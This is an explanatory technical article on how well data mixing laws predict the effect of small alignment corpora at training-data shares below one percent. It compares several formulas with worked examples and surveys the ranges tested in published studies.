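# Predicting the effect of small safety and alignment corpora from data mixing laws at shares below one percent

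## What is a data mixing law, and why is a share below one percent a special case?

A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a language model's error on some kind of text from the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data. Researchers obtain the formula by training many small models on different mixtures and fitting a curve to the results. They then use it to choose the data for a large model, which they can usually train only once.

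Such a combination consists mainly of material such as web pages, computer code and books. Text written to make a model safer or better behaved is often under one percent of the total. A formula that works well for code at 30 percent may not work for such a small share, because of which combinations researchers try.

### Sources, shares and losses

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses billions or trillions of tokens of text from several sources, also called domains. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that most researchers define domains by the text's origin. Some now group documents by topic instead.

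How the training data is divided into sources matters when one source is small. Suppose the source is a set of stories about AI systems that behave well. Even if its share is zero, the training data still includes any web pages that discuss AI, so the model still sees text on the subject.

A source's share is the fraction of training tokens that come from it, so the shares in a mixture sum to one. Dai and Zheng (2026) write the share as h in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. If developers trained once on all their text, each source would have what *LinMix* (2026) calls its natural proportion. They can choose a larger share by repeating a source or a smaller one by leaving part of it out.

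Researchers measure the result by holding back some text from each source and computing the domain loss on it. This loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each held-out token, measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats means that the model gave the correct tokens a probability of about 5 percent (as a geometric mean), and a loss of 2 nats means about 14 percent, so lower is better. A trained model has one domain loss for each source. Someone who adds a small source wants the loss on that source to fall and the other losses to stay the same.

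A low loss on alignment documents means only that the model predicts such documents well. Finding out whether it also behaves as they recommend requires a separate measurement.

### How researchers make a mixing law

Trying out candidate mixtures on the large model itself is out of the question, since even one candidate costs a full pretraining run. The work therefore happens on proxy runs, which are small and cheap:

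1. Choose a set of mixtures, each one a list of shares that sum to one.
2. Train a small model on each mixture, keeping the model size and the number of tokens the same, so that only the mixture differs.
3. Measure the domain losses of every trained model.
4. Pick a functional form, meaning a type of formula with unknown constants, and adjust the constants until the formula comes as close as possible to the measured losses.
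5. Enter the shares of a mixture that nobody has trained on, and read off the predicted loss.

In symbols, the fitted function f stands in for an unknown true relation:

L_i(h_1, …, h_K) ≈ f_i(h_1, …, h_K)

Here L_i is the loss on source i and K is the number of sources. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose an exponential for f in *Data Mixing Laws*. Others have used straight lines, power functions and collections of decision trees.

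*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) uses the RegMix method as its worked example. RegMix's developers drew 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained a separate small model on 1 billion tokens of each. Each model had 1 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while large models have many billions. They fitted a predictor to the 512 results, used it to score a large pool of simulated mixtures, and took the best of these for training at larger scale.

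That last step is usually the goal. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine as three steps, the third of which is a search for the mixture with the best predicted performance. A developer with a small alignment corpus tends to want something narrower, which is the effect of that corpus at shares such as 0.1, 0.3 and 1 percent. A formula can rank whole mixtures well and still predict these effects poorly, because they depend on the shape of a single curve close to zero.

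A mixing law uses results from tried mixtures to predict results for untried ones, but only at a fixed model size. Predicting results for a large model from small ones also requires assuming either that the better mixture for a small model is also better for a large one, or that loss falls with model size and training length along a known curve.

### The simplex and the strip along its edge

Since shares cannot be negative and must sum to one, the possible mixtures form a definite shape, the simplex. With two sources it is a line segment. With three it is a triangle:

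```
              alignment corpus 100%
                       /\
                      /  \
                     /    \
                    /      \
                   /        \
                  /          \
                 /            \
                /              \
               /________________\   alignment corpus 1%
              /__________________\  alignment corpus 0%
        web 100%              code 100%
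```

Each corner is a training set made of one source only. Along the bottom edge, the model trains only on web text and code, and a point's height above that edge gives the alignment corpus's share. Every mixture with less than one percent alignment data lies in the strip between the two lowest lines. The drawing makes this strip far too thick. At true scale it takes up a hundredth of the triangle's height and just under 2 percent of its area (1 − 0.99² = 0.0199). If 32 mixtures were scattered evenly at random over the triangle, an average of 0.6 would land in the strip.

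The triangle also shows that one share can't rise unless another falls. Mao and Du compare data mixing to the experiments that food and chemical producers run on recipes, where the effect of an ingredient always includes the effect of having less of something else. Suppose the background mix is 70 percent web text and 30 percent code, and the small source gets 1 percent. If web text and code shrink in proportion, the new mixture has 69.3 percent web text and 29.7 percent code. If only code shrinks, it has 70 percent web text and 29 percent code. These mixtures are different points in the strip and may well have different losses. A statement about "the effect of one percent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the displaced source, meaning the data whose share fell.

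### From share to tokens to repetitions

A share is a fraction, and a small corpus also has an absolute size. Two formulas connect them:

tokens seen = share × total training tokens

repetition count = tokens seen ÷ unique tokens in the source

Unique tokens are the tokens of the corpus counted once. In a run of 100 billion tokens, a share of 0.1 percent is 100 million tokens, so the model passes twice over a corpus of 50 million unique tokens. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) sets the amount of unique data, as a fraction of the training run, and the number of repetitions. The share is the product of the two, which in the example above is 0.05 percent times 2, or 0.1 percent.

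In the next table, the corpus stays at 50 million tokens and the share at 0.1 percent, and only the length of training changes. The figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Total training tokens | Tokens seen from the source | Repetition count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 0.02 |
| 10 billion | 10 million | 0.2 |
| 100 billion | 100 million | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 20 |

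A model trained on 1 billion tokens, the length of a RegMix proxy run, gets through a fiftieth of the corpus, while one trained on a trillion goes through all of it twenty times. The share is the same in every row, but the difference in repetition makes it odd to treat these runs as equivalent. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) identifies this difference between proxy and target runs as a confounder that mixing research has tended to overlook. The difference is greatest when one source is limited and the other is not. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies mixtures of a limited target source and a generic source large enough never to repeat. An alignment corpus mixed into web text fits this description.

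### Why alignment corpora end up in the strip

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most of that work happens after pretraining, but some researchers now add alignment documents to the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used synthetic articles, textbook chapters and stories in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and takes the aligned option. They added 5 billion tokens of these to 500 billion tokens of web text, a share of just under one percent. Other corpora are far smaller. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) trained a model on 5.12 million tokens of documents meant to instil compassion for animals. A single pass over that many tokens would be about 0.005 percent of a 100-billion-token run.

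Good alignment text is expensive when human experts write it, which can help explain such sizes, but expense is much less of a limit for synthetic text. Tice and colleagues had six language models produce nearly 15 million documents, some 11 billion tokens, about half showing aligned behaviour and half misaligned. All of these documents grew out of 2,671 test questions, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question, so the number of distinct situations stayed modest. An alignment corpus can therefore be limited in the situations it covers even when a model could keep adding text.

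Under a fixed token budget, every token of alignment text also replaces a token of code, mathematics or general prose that would have made the model more capable. Developers want to lose as little capability as possible, so they want to know the smallest share of alignment text that has the intended effect. Each of the runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, so testing ten shares directly at that scale would take about 200,000 hours. A law fitted on proxy runs that need less computing would help greatly, provided that it holds at shares below one percent.

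### The interpolation argument and where it fails

Ye and colleagues argue that predicting an unseen mixture "only involves interpolating among seen mixtures", because shares lie between 0 and 1. Scaling laws for model size, by contrast, may have to extrapolate to a model a thousand times larger than any in the fit. Ye and colleagues infer that many types of formula should predict decently, and they look for a simple one.

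A share below one percent does lie within the simplex, between the limits of 0 and 1. But interpolation requires trained mixtures on both sides of the target mixture and reasonably near it, and those limits do not provide them.

Ye and colleagues settled the form of their formula with two experiments, neither of which included a nonzero share below 12.5 percent. In the simpler one, they mixed code with web text and set the code share to 25, 37.5, 50, 62.5 or 75 percent, so a prediction for 1 percent code is an extrapolation. In the other, they mixed three sources in steps of 12.5 percent and allowed zeros. A prediction for 1 percent is then an interpolation, but the nearest trained shares are zero and 12.5 percent.

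Such a gap leaves the loss at small shares uncertain, as an invented example shows. If the loss on the small source is 3.00 nats in the zero-share run and 2.40 nats at 12.5 percent, a straight line between the two predicts a loss of 2.95 at 1 percent. A curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens might predict 2.70, and one that stays level up to 2 percent and then falls predicts 3.00. All three fit both runs. Runs at 25 or 50 percent can help to choose among them only if one formula holds down to the smallest shares, which is in doubt.

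A small error in the predicted loss can be a very large error in the predicted effect of an alignment corpus, and people add the corpus for its effect. If the straight line is right, using the zero-share loss of 3.00 as the prediction for a 1 percent share is off by less than 2 percent, which may be accurate enough for the loss itself. But using it amounts to predicting no effect, whereas the change in the example is 0.05 nats on the straight line, 0.30 on the steep curve and zero only on the level one.

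In an appendix, Ye and colleagues acknowledge a related point, that mixtures from one small region can hardly support a law for the whole space. For their larger experiment, they generated candidate mixtures by repeatedly halving each source's share, which reaches lower shares than evenly spaced steps do. A rare source poses the opposite problem. The trained mixtures may cover nearly the whole triangle and miss only the strip, 2 percent of the area, where the developer needs the prediction. With no run inside the strip, the prediction at 1 percent depends mostly on which functional form the researcher chose.

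## What does each formula predict as a share approaches zero?

A formula's prediction for a very small source can be described by its level, which is the predicted loss at a share of zero, and its slope, which is how fast the loss changes as the share rises from zero. If the slope is finite, the effect of a small share is roughly the slope times the share. With a slope of −2, for example, a share of 1 percent (0.01) lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats, and a share of 0.1 percent lowers it by about 0.002. Some formulas have an infinite slope at zero, so tiny shares have a much larger effect than proportional scaling suggests, while others have a slope of zero, so tiny shares have almost no effect.

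In the formulas below, h without a subscript is the share of the small source, and L is the loss on held-out text from that source unless stated otherwise. The background sources keep their relative proportions as h changes, so a source j that makes up a fraction b_j of the background has a share of (1 − h)b_j in the whole mixture.

### The exponential law

The formula that Ye and colleagues chose is:

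L = c + k exp(t_1 h_1 + … + t_K h_K)

The constant c is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and k sets the size of the rest. Each source has a coefficient t, which is negative if the source lowers the loss. Write t for the small source's coefficient and T for the average coefficient of the background, weighted by the fractions b_j. The formula then reduces to a curve in h alone:

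L(h) = c + k e^T exp((t − T)h)

At a share of zero, the loss is c + k e^T and its slope is k e^T (t − T). Both are finite, so when the share is very small, a tenth of it has about a tenth of the effect. If t − T is −4.23, a value used again below, the effect of a 1 percent share is within about 2 percent of strict proportionality.

The T in the slope stands for the data that the alignment corpus displaces. If the corpus displaces only code, the code coefficient replaces T. The same corpus could therefore lower a given loss when it displaces one source and raise it when it displaces another.

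An exponential can't fall steeply near zero and still be falling noticeably at 30 percent. If the first 0.1 percent of data removed a tenth of the reducible loss (the part above c), t − T would have to be about −105, and less than a ten-thousandth of the reducible loss would remain at a share of 10 percent. If a researcher has runs at 10, 30 and 50 percent and the loss is still dropping between them, the fitted coefficient will be modest, so the formula will predict a gentle fall near zero, where the researcher has no measurements.

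Ye and colleagues arrived at the exponential by looking at plots. When they subtracted a constant from each loss in their code-and-web experiment, the logarithm of what was left fell on a straight line against the share. For three sources they then compared four ways of combining exponentials. The one they adopted, M4, puts a single weighted sum in the exponent, as above. M1 gives each source its own exponential and adds them up:

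L = c + k_1 exp(t_1 h_1) + … + k_K exp(t_K h_K)

M1 and M4 both predicted reliably, and Ye and colleagues chose M4 because it has fewer constants. Like M4, M1 has a finite level and slope at zero, but its separate exponentials let the loss change steeply at first with one source's share and gently with the others'. M3, which multiplies the shares together in the exponent, fitted far worse than either. It also behaves oddly at zero, because the product vanishes when any share is zero, so every mixture missing a source gets the same predicted loss, whichever source is missing.

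They did not consider a power law, although power laws are the usual choice for model size and training length. Their reason was that a power law in the share goes to infinity as the share goes to zero, whereas observed losses stay at 10 nats or less because models generalise from one domain to another.

### BiMix, a power law that diverges

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, chose a power law anyway. Their law has two inputs, the share of a source and the number of training steps s:

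L = (A / h^γ) × (B / s^β + C)

The original paper uses α for the exponent of the share, but we use γ here to make it easier to compare with the formulas below. For a fixed length of training, everything except the share h combines into one constant G, so the loss is L = G h^(−γ). As h goes to zero, the loss goes to infinity and its slope, −γG h^(−γ−1), goes to minus infinity.

The objection from Ye and colleagues is correct at a share of zero but matters little at any share a developer could choose. In an invented case where the loss is 2.5 nats at 10 percent and γ is 0.05, each tenfold cut in the share raises the loss by 12 percent, to 2.81 nats at 1 percent and 3.15 at 0.1 percent. These are reasonable losses, since a model that guessed uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary that Ge and colleagues used would have a loss of 10.8 nats. The curve gets that high only at a share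 of about one in fifty trillion, where a run of a trillion tokens would contain, on average, a fiftieth of a token from the source.

A more practical problem is that BiMix gives no baseline for measuring the effect of an alignment corpus. That effect is the loss without the corpus minus the loss with it, and BiMix predicts an infinite loss without it. The formula can be used to compare a 0.1 percent share with a 1 percent share, but not to compare either with zero. This problem would not have arisen in Ge and colleagues' experiments, because every source in their mixtures had a share above zero. They restrict the law to domains that appear in both training and evaluation, and they warn that it may not hold under extreme conditions.

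BiMix also leaves the other sources out of the formula. The predicted loss on alignment documents depends on their share of the mix, regardless of whether the rest is code or philosophy. When a background source gives up share, the law can only predict a higher loss on that source. If the source has γ = 0.05 and loses 1 percent of its share, its predicted loss rises by about 0.05 percent, whatever text replaces it. Leaving out the other sources also means fewer constants. At a fixed training length, BiMix needs two per domain, while the exponential needs two plus one for every source.

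### The D-CPT Law and its small constant

A simple repair is to add something to the share before raising it to a power. Que, Liu and colleagues, in *D-CPT Law*, did this for continual pretraining, in which developers take a finished model and train it further on a mixture of general text and text from one domain, such as law or chemistry. Their formula includes the model size N and the number of training tokens D:

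L = E + A/N^α + B h^η / D^β + C / (h + ε)^γ

The last term accounts for most of the change in loss near zero. Que and colleagues observed that the loss drops quickly at first and then more slowly as the domain's share grows. A power function has that shape, and the small positive constant ε keeps it finite at zero. At a share of zero, the loss is E + A/N^α + C/ε^γ. Que and colleagues require η to be greater than 1, so the B term has zero slope there and the slope of the loss is −γC/ε^(γ+1).

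Both results are finite, but they depend heavily on ε, which is roughly the share at which the curve starts to flatten. If γ = 1, for example, raising the domain share from zero to 0.1 percent removes about 1 percent of the last term when ε is 0.1, 9 percent when ε is 0.01, and half when ε is 0.001. One can interpret ε as the amount of domain data that the rest of the model's training was already equivalent to, but Que and colleagues introduce it only to keep the formula stable.

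Que and colleagues fit ε along with the other constants and report that it is typically near 0.1. Their smallest nonzero share was also 10 percent, so a bend at 0.5 percent would have fallen between their runs, and the fitted ε is poor evidence against one. They also assume the negative slope at zero, by constraining the constants so that the loss must fall as the share rises. This rules out a flat or rising start before the fit begins.

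Que and colleagues' comparison of alternative formulas is evidence that a good fit does little to constrain predictions at a share of zero. One alternative replaces the powers of the share with exponentials. It explained 97.8 percent of the variance in the domain losses, against 98.0 percent for the chosen formula, and they rejected it because it did not guarantee the trends they wanted. Another keeps the last term but replaces B h^η with B e^h, and it fit about as well. Yet these formulas make different predictions for a model that gets no domain data. In the chosen formula, the B term is zero at h = 0, so the domain loss does not depend on how long the further training lasts. With B e^h, the term B/D^β remains, so longer training still lowers the domain loss.

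### The additive law and its exponent

Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, keep the loss finite in a different way, by letting every source contribute to the same sum:

L = E + 1 / (C_1 h_1^γ_1 + … + C_K h_K^γ_K) + A/N^α + B/D^β

The additive law adds the effect of the mixture to the effects of model size and training length. The mixture term is the reciprocal of a sum in which each source contributes C h^γ, where h is the source's share, C is how useful it is, and γ is how its usefulness grows with its share. When the small source's share is zero, its contribution drops out and the mixture term equals 1/S_0, where S_0 is the sum over the other sources. This is finite as long as at least one of them helps. If none does, the mixture term becomes 1/(C h^γ) and diverges as h approaches zero, much as BiMix does. The loss therefore stays finite here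 because of the transfer between domains that Ye and colleagues pointed to.

Now add a little of the small source, with constants C and γ. To a first approximation, its own contribution lowers the loss by C h^γ / S_0². The derivative of h^γ is γ h^(γ−1), so γ decides how the curve begins:

- With γ below 1, the slope at zero is minus infinity. For γ = 0.5, cutting a small dose to a tenth still leaves 32 percent of its effect.
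- With γ equal to 1, the slope is finite and a tenth of the dose has a tenth of the effect, as in the exponential law.
- With γ above 1, the slope of the source's own contribution is zero. For γ = 2, a tenth of the dose has a hundredth of the effect.

When γ is above 1, the loss rises slightly before it falls if the background data displaced by the small source was helping. As the small source's share grows from zero, the background's terms shrink in direct proportion to that share, while the small source's own term grows more slowly at first. Theories in which sources compete for a model's limited capacity can also predict that the loss barely changes at first.

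A single fitted exponent, γ, determines whether the formula predicts that 0.1 percent of alignment text has a large effect for its size or almost none. Shukor and colleagues fitted their exponents on mixtures where every source made up at least about 10 percent. Whether γ comes out at 0.8 or 1.2 therefore depends on how the curve bends at large shares, and the formula extrapolates that bend to zero.

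They also propose a joint law that makes A and B depend on the mixture. Each is a weighted sum of the shares, with the whole sum raised to a power, for example A = (C_1^A h_1 + … + C_K^A h_K)^γ_A, where the superscripts on the constants are labels. The individual shares have no exponents, so the new terms change linearly as a share approaches zero, as long as the background keeps the sum above zero. The first mixture term is unchanged and still determines whether the slope is infinite.

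Shukor and colleagues also tried a simpler version with one exponent for all sources, whose mixture term is (C_1 h_1 + … + C_K h_K)^γ. Its slope at zero is finite whenever the background data keep the sum positive. Its average error for language models was 1.70 percent, compared with 1.39 percent for the additive law, but it had the lower error for vision models.

### RegMix, as a line and as trees

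RegMix treats the problem as ordinary regression. In its linear version, which Shukor and colleagues used for comparison, the loss is a weighted sum of the shares:

L = a + w_1 h_1 + … + w_K h_K

If the small source has weight w and the background has average weight W, the linear formula predicts a loss of a + W at zero share and a slope of w − W at every share. It therefore predicts that one percent of alignment text has the same effect whether the model has seen none of it before or a lot. If the true curve is steep at first and flat later, a line fitted at large shares will understate the effect of a small share.

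The other version of RegMix uses decision trees. A tree sorts mixtures by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the code share is above 20 percent, and gives the same prediction for all mixtures with the same answers. RegMix adds up the predictions of many trees, so the total also changes only in steps. Below the lowest threshold that any tree uses for the small source's share, changing that share doesn't change the prediction, so the slope at zero is zero.

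A tree can only place a split between shares that the researcher has tried. If some runs have none of the small source and the next lowest have 1 percent, a typical fit puts the split halfway, at 0.5 percent. The formula then predicts no effect at 0.4 percent and the full effect of a 1 percent share at 0.6. Fitting software usually also demands a minimum number of runs on each side of a split, which pushes the lowest split higher when few runs have small shares. A plot of this prediction would look like a threshold, but its location would come from the choice of runs. (Splits on other sources can add a small step when the background shrinks, but at shares below one percent the background hardly moves.)

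### Two curves that agree above 10 percent

Since the formulas disagree so much about the edge, one might hope that a good fit elsewhere would show which is right. An invented example shows why it may not. Curve A has the form of the additive law with γ = 0.5 and a constant contribution from the background:

A: L = 2 + 1 / (1 + 3h^0.5)

Curve B is an exponential whose constants make it meet A at shares of 10, 30 and 50 percent:

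B: L = 2.277 + 0.361 exp(−4.23h)

| Share of small source | Curve A (nats) | Curve B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 2.638 |
| 0.1% | 2.913 | 2.636 |
| 1% | 2.769 | 2.623 |
| 10% | 2.513 | 2.513 |
| 20% | 2.427 | 2.432 |
| 30% | 2.378 | 2.378 |
| 50% | 2.320 | 2.321 |

Between 10 and 50 percent, the curves differ by at most about 0.006 nats. To tell them apart there, a researcher would need measurements more precise than that, taken between the points where the curves meet. At zero, the curves differ by about 0.36 nats, sixty times as much.

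The predicted effects differ even more. For the first 0.1 percent of data, curve A gives a gain of 0.087 nats and curve B a gain of 0.0015, a ratio of about 57. For the first 1 percent, the gains are 0.231 and 0.015, a ratio of about 15. The two curves would also lead a developer to different decisions, because cutting the corpus from 1 percent to 0.1 percent keeps 38 percent of the benefit on curve A but only 10 percent on curve B. On curve A, that might be a good trade if the text is expensive.

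A BiMix curve, 2.242 h^(−0.0496), stays within 0.002 nats of curve A from 10 to 50 percent, closer than the exponential does, but it goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. Of the four formulas, only the linear one would fit noticeably badly at the large shares. The best straight line through A's values at 10, 30 and 50 percent misses the middle value by 0.026 nats.

These curves are invented, but real fits show the same ambiguity. Shukor and colleagues fitted the additive law and the M1 sum of exponentials to the same 25 mixtures and tested both on mixtures left out of the fit. On Wikipedia text, both had an average error below 0.2 percent. Yet M1 always has a finite slope at zero, while the additive law can have an infinite one. A good fit over a wide range of shares therefore does not show which formula is right near zero. It can rule out a formula as inflexible as a straight line,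 but several others will usually fit well.

### What a zero-share run settles

The extra evidence that takes the least compute is one run with none of the small source, which measures the loss at zero share directly. If curve A is correct, the run gives a loss of 3.00 nats and rules out curve B, which predicts 2.64. The run also gives the total reduction in loss between zero and the lowest share tried, which here is 0.49 nats between zero and 10 percent.

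A zero-share run can't be used to fit BiMix, because the formula has no finite value at zero, but it can still reveal a contradiction. The BiMix curve above predicts a loss of 3.16 nats at 0.1 percent. If the measured loss at zero were 3.00, the curve would imply that training on a little alignment text makes the model worse at predicting alignment text than training on none.

A zero-share run doesn't reveal how the gain is spread out between zero and the next share. Two more invented curves show how much freedom is left. Each adds a term to curve B that is large at zero and has almost died out by 10 percent:

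C: L = 2.277 + 0.361 exp(−4.23h) + 0.362 exp(−60h)

D: L = 2.277 + 0.361 exp(−4.23h) + 0.362 exp(−(25h)²)

Curves C and D both equal 3.00 at zero and stay within about 0.006 nats of curve A from 10 to 50 percent, so they would pass the new test and all the old ones. But for the first 0.1 percent of data, A gives a gain of 0.087 nats, C gives 0.023 and D gives 0.0017, so the largest gain is still about 50 times the smallest. Curve C is the M1 formula that Ye and colleagues considered, applied to two sources. Curve D is almost flat at first and falls mostly between 1 and 6 percent.

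Only runs at shares between zero and 10 percent can distinguish A, C and D. At 1 percent their losses are 2.77, 2.82 and 2.96 nats, so a single run at that share would distinguish D from the other two. The next table gives the level and slope of each formula at zero, and what a zero-share run would add to a fit. E′ stands for all the terms of the additive law that do not depend on the mixture.

| Formula | Loss at zero share | Slope at zero share | What a zero-share run adds |
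|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (M4) | c + k e^T | k e^T (t − T), finite | The level; the slope follows only if the exponential form is right |
| BiMix | Infinite | Minus infinity | Nothing that the fit can use |
| D-CPT | E + A/N^α + C/ε^γ | −γC/ε^(γ+1), finite | The size of C/ε^γ, but not ε by itself |
| Additive | E′ + 1/S_0 | Minus infinity if γ < 1; finite if γ = 1; zero if γ > 1, apart from displacement | The contribution of the other sources, but not γ by itself |
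| RegMix, linear | a + W | w − W, the same at every share | One more point on the line |
| RegMix, trees | The value of the lowest step | Zero | A value for the lowest step, but no slope |

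## How low have the laws been tested, and how well did they predict there?

Most published tests of data mixing laws use shares of 10 percent or more. Some researchers drew their mixtures at random, which gave them a few smaller shares, but they report errors averaged over all shares and sources. This average can be low even if the law predicts poorly below one percent.

### The range of shares in each study

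In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) fitted the exponential law to mixtures from SlimPajama, a public text collection with seven sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and books. The table compares their experiments with those of Ye and colleagues, Shukor and colleagues, and Dai and Zheng. M and B stand for million and billion parameters. R² is the fraction of the variation in the losses that a fitted formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

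| Study | Sources | Mixtures | Model size | Lowest nonzero share | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 2 | 5 | 70M, 160M | 25% | A straight line on a log plot |
| Ye and colleagues | 3 | 32 | – | 12.5% | 0.007 to 0.037 nats on 8 new mixtures |
| Shukor and colleagues | 7 | Up to 60 per size | 412M to 1.4B | 10% | 1.39% (additive) and 1.30% (joint) on 3B models |
| Shukor and colleagues | 4 | 84 | 200M | 10%, judging by the number of mixtures | 0.12% to 0.19% (additive) on 59 new mixtures |
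| Chen and colleagues | 2 | 9 | 160M | 10% | R² of 0.987 to 0.990 on the fitted runs |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 | 10 | 160M | Random | R² of 0.989 to 0.991 on the fitted runs |
| Chen and colleagues | 7 | 40 | 160M | Random | R² of 0.997 on the fitted runs |
| Dai and Zheng | 17 | 64 | 1B | Random, with some zeros | 1.53% (their own model) and 2.21% (additive) on new mixtures |

The D-CPT Law belongs with the middle rows, since its lowest nonzero share was also 10 percent. RegMix belongs with the last row, because Dai and Zheng reused 64 models that RegMix had trained on random mixtures of the Pile.

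A floor of 10 percent per source rules out most mixtures when there are many sources. With seven sources, the minimum shares add up to 70 percent, so no source can exceed 40 percent. The allowed mixtures fill 0.3⁶, or about 0.07 percent, of the simplex's volume. With four sources, they fill 0.6³, or about 22 percent. In both cases, a mixture with one percent of some source lies outside the allowed region, so predicting its loss means extrapolating.

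Shukor and colleagues state a minimum share of 10 percent in their description of the method, and the size of their four-source experiment is consistent with it. They used 84 mixtures, which is exactly the number of ways to divide a mixture among four sources in steps of 10 percent without leaving any source at zero. They fitted each formula to 25 of these mixtures and tested it on the other 59. If the mixtures came from this grid, no test mixture had a share below 10 percent.

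### What the additive law's average hides

The additive law's error of 1.39 percent on the 3B models is an average over seven sources that differ greatly. C4 and Common Crawl are web text, and StackExchange is a set of question-and-answer sites.

| Source | Additive law, fitted runs | Additive law, 3B models | Joint law, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.29% | 0.31% | 0.34% |
| StackExchange | 0.51% | 0.36% | 0.47% |
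| Common Crawl | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.90% |
| Books | 0.29% | 0.80% | 1.19% |
| GitHub | 0.65% | 1.17% | 2.51% |
| Scientific papers | 0.50% | 2.09% | 1.62% |
| Wikipedia | 0.92% | 4.45% | 2.09% |

The error on Wikipedia is 14 times the error on C4. If the loss on Wikipedia were 2 nats, an error of 4.45 percent would be about 0.09 nats. That is less than the effect of a one percent share on the invented curve A (0.23 nats) but six times the effect on curve B (0.015 nats).

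Wikipedia's small share of SlimPajama (3.8 percent, compared with 26.7 percent for C4) probably does not explain its error. StackExchange has an even smaller share, 3.3 percent, and one of the lowest errors. The fitting runs also did not follow these natural proportions.

Model size is a more likely explanation for the Wikipedia error. Shukor and colleagues fitted the law to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict losses for models of 3 billion. The joint law, which lets the benefit of a larger model depend on the mixture, cuts the Wikipedia error by more than half. In the four-source experiment, the additive law's error on Wikipedia was 0.18 percent when model size stayed fixed, but 1.11 percent when they predicted the loss of a model of about 1 billion parameters from smaller ones. A developer who fits a law on proxy runs needs predictions for a larger model, so the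 relevant error includes the error from extrapolating to that size.

Low shares could still have contributed to the 3B errors. Those errors come from only four mixtures, which Shukor and colleagues do not list, so they don't show how the law performs below 10 percent.

### A 7B model below the floor

Shukor and colleagues trained larger models on mixtures with shares below 10 percent. They chose one of these mixtures to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, which they describe as a small, high-quality dataset used for model alignment. OpenHermes was not one of the seven training sources, but they measured the loss on it in every run, fitted the additive law to those losses, and computed the mixture of sources with the lowest predicted loss.

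The law's mixture had no Wikipedia, and the researchers raised its share to 1 percent by hand. The final mixture also had 4.8 percent books, 6.6 percent GitHub and 9.4 percent scientific papers. They trained a 7B model on 150 billion tokens of this mixture and compared it with three others of the same size. One used equal shares, another used SlimPajama's natural proportions, and the third used the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over the seven sources. The model trained on the OpenHermes mixture had the lowest loss on OpenHermes.

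This result supports using the law to choose a mixture, but it doesn't measure how accurately the law predicts loss. The learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) stayed constant after a short warm-up in the fitting runs but fell over the course of training in the 7B runs. Shukor and colleagues say this change made it impossible to extrapolate the law to the 7B runs, so there was no predicted loss to compare with the measured one. There was also no run without Wikipedia to show whether raising its share to 1 percent had helped.

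In the additive law, a source with a positive constant and an exponent below 1 has an infinite slope at zero, so the best mixture always contains at least a little of it. The fit must therefore have given Wikipedia a constant of zero or an exponent of at least 1, unless its zero share is a tiny share rounded down. Either way, the zero is extrapolated from mixtures with at least 10 percent Wikipedia.

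The OpenHermes experiment is partly relevant to alignment corpora because it predicts the loss on alignment data. But no run included any OpenHermes data in training, so the experiment can show which ordinary sources help a model predict such data, not how much the loss would fall if developers added some of it.

### What an R² of 0.991 means for small effects

In their two-source experiments, Chen and colleagues used shares from 10 to 90 percent in steps of 10. With three and seven sources, they drew shares at random from Dirichlet distributions and did not report the lowest share. Their settings imply that any one source would fall below one percent in about 2 percent of draws. On average, that is 0.2 runs per source in each three-source sweep of 10 mixtures, and 0.8 in the seven-source sweep of 40.

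The average R² over the six combinations of sources was 0.991. Chen and colleagues calculated it on the same runs they used to fit the formula, so it measures how well the exponential fits known losses and does not test its predictions for new mixtures.

R² also depends on how much the losses vary. They vary a lot in a sweep from 10 to 90 percent, so a formula can account for nearly all of the variation and still miss small differences. The mean squared error, which is the average of the squared misses, is more useful here. It averaged 0.00089, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.03 nats. The whole effect of a one percent share on curve B is half as large as that miss. The seven-source sweep had the highest R², 0.997, but also the largest mean squared error, 0.002, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.045 nats.

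The runs were also short. Based on the batch sizes that Chen and colleagues give, a run with two or three sources used about 82 million tokens, and a run with seven used about 655 million. One percent of the shorter run is only 820,000 tokens.

They also found that the exponential fits Books and C4 badly. When they mixed the two, the loss on Books fell at first as its share grew, but then rose again as C4 became scarce. Apparently a model learns to predict books better if some of its training data is web text. With two sources, the exponential law can only rise throughout or fall throughout, so it can't fit this curve, and its R² dropped to 0.558.

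Chen and colleagues note that this misfit lies near the edge of the simplex, where losses tend to be high, so it matters little for finding the best mixture. In one case that supports this, the fitted law put the best split at 17.6 to 82.4 percent, and a direct search found 20 to 80. But a developer with a small alignment corpus considers only mixtures near the edge. The Books curve also suggests that a little of one source can noticeably improve the loss on another, and the developer would want to measure that effect.

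A good fit did not always produce a good mixture either. When Chen and colleagues allowed 10 full-length runs for fitting the exponential law, the mixtures chosen with it did worse than equal shares in two of the six combinations, including the one with all seven sources. They suspect that 10 runs are too few for that many sources. The R² of 0.997 for seven sources came from 40 mixtures, so it is a poor guide to what a developer with 10 runs can expect.

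### Instruction data

One Aioli experiment used data closer to alignment text than Wikipedia or GitHub is. Chen and colleagues finetuned a pretrained model with 160 million parameters on mixtures of nine instruction-following tasks. They drew 50 random mixtures and fitted the exponential law to the loss on each task.

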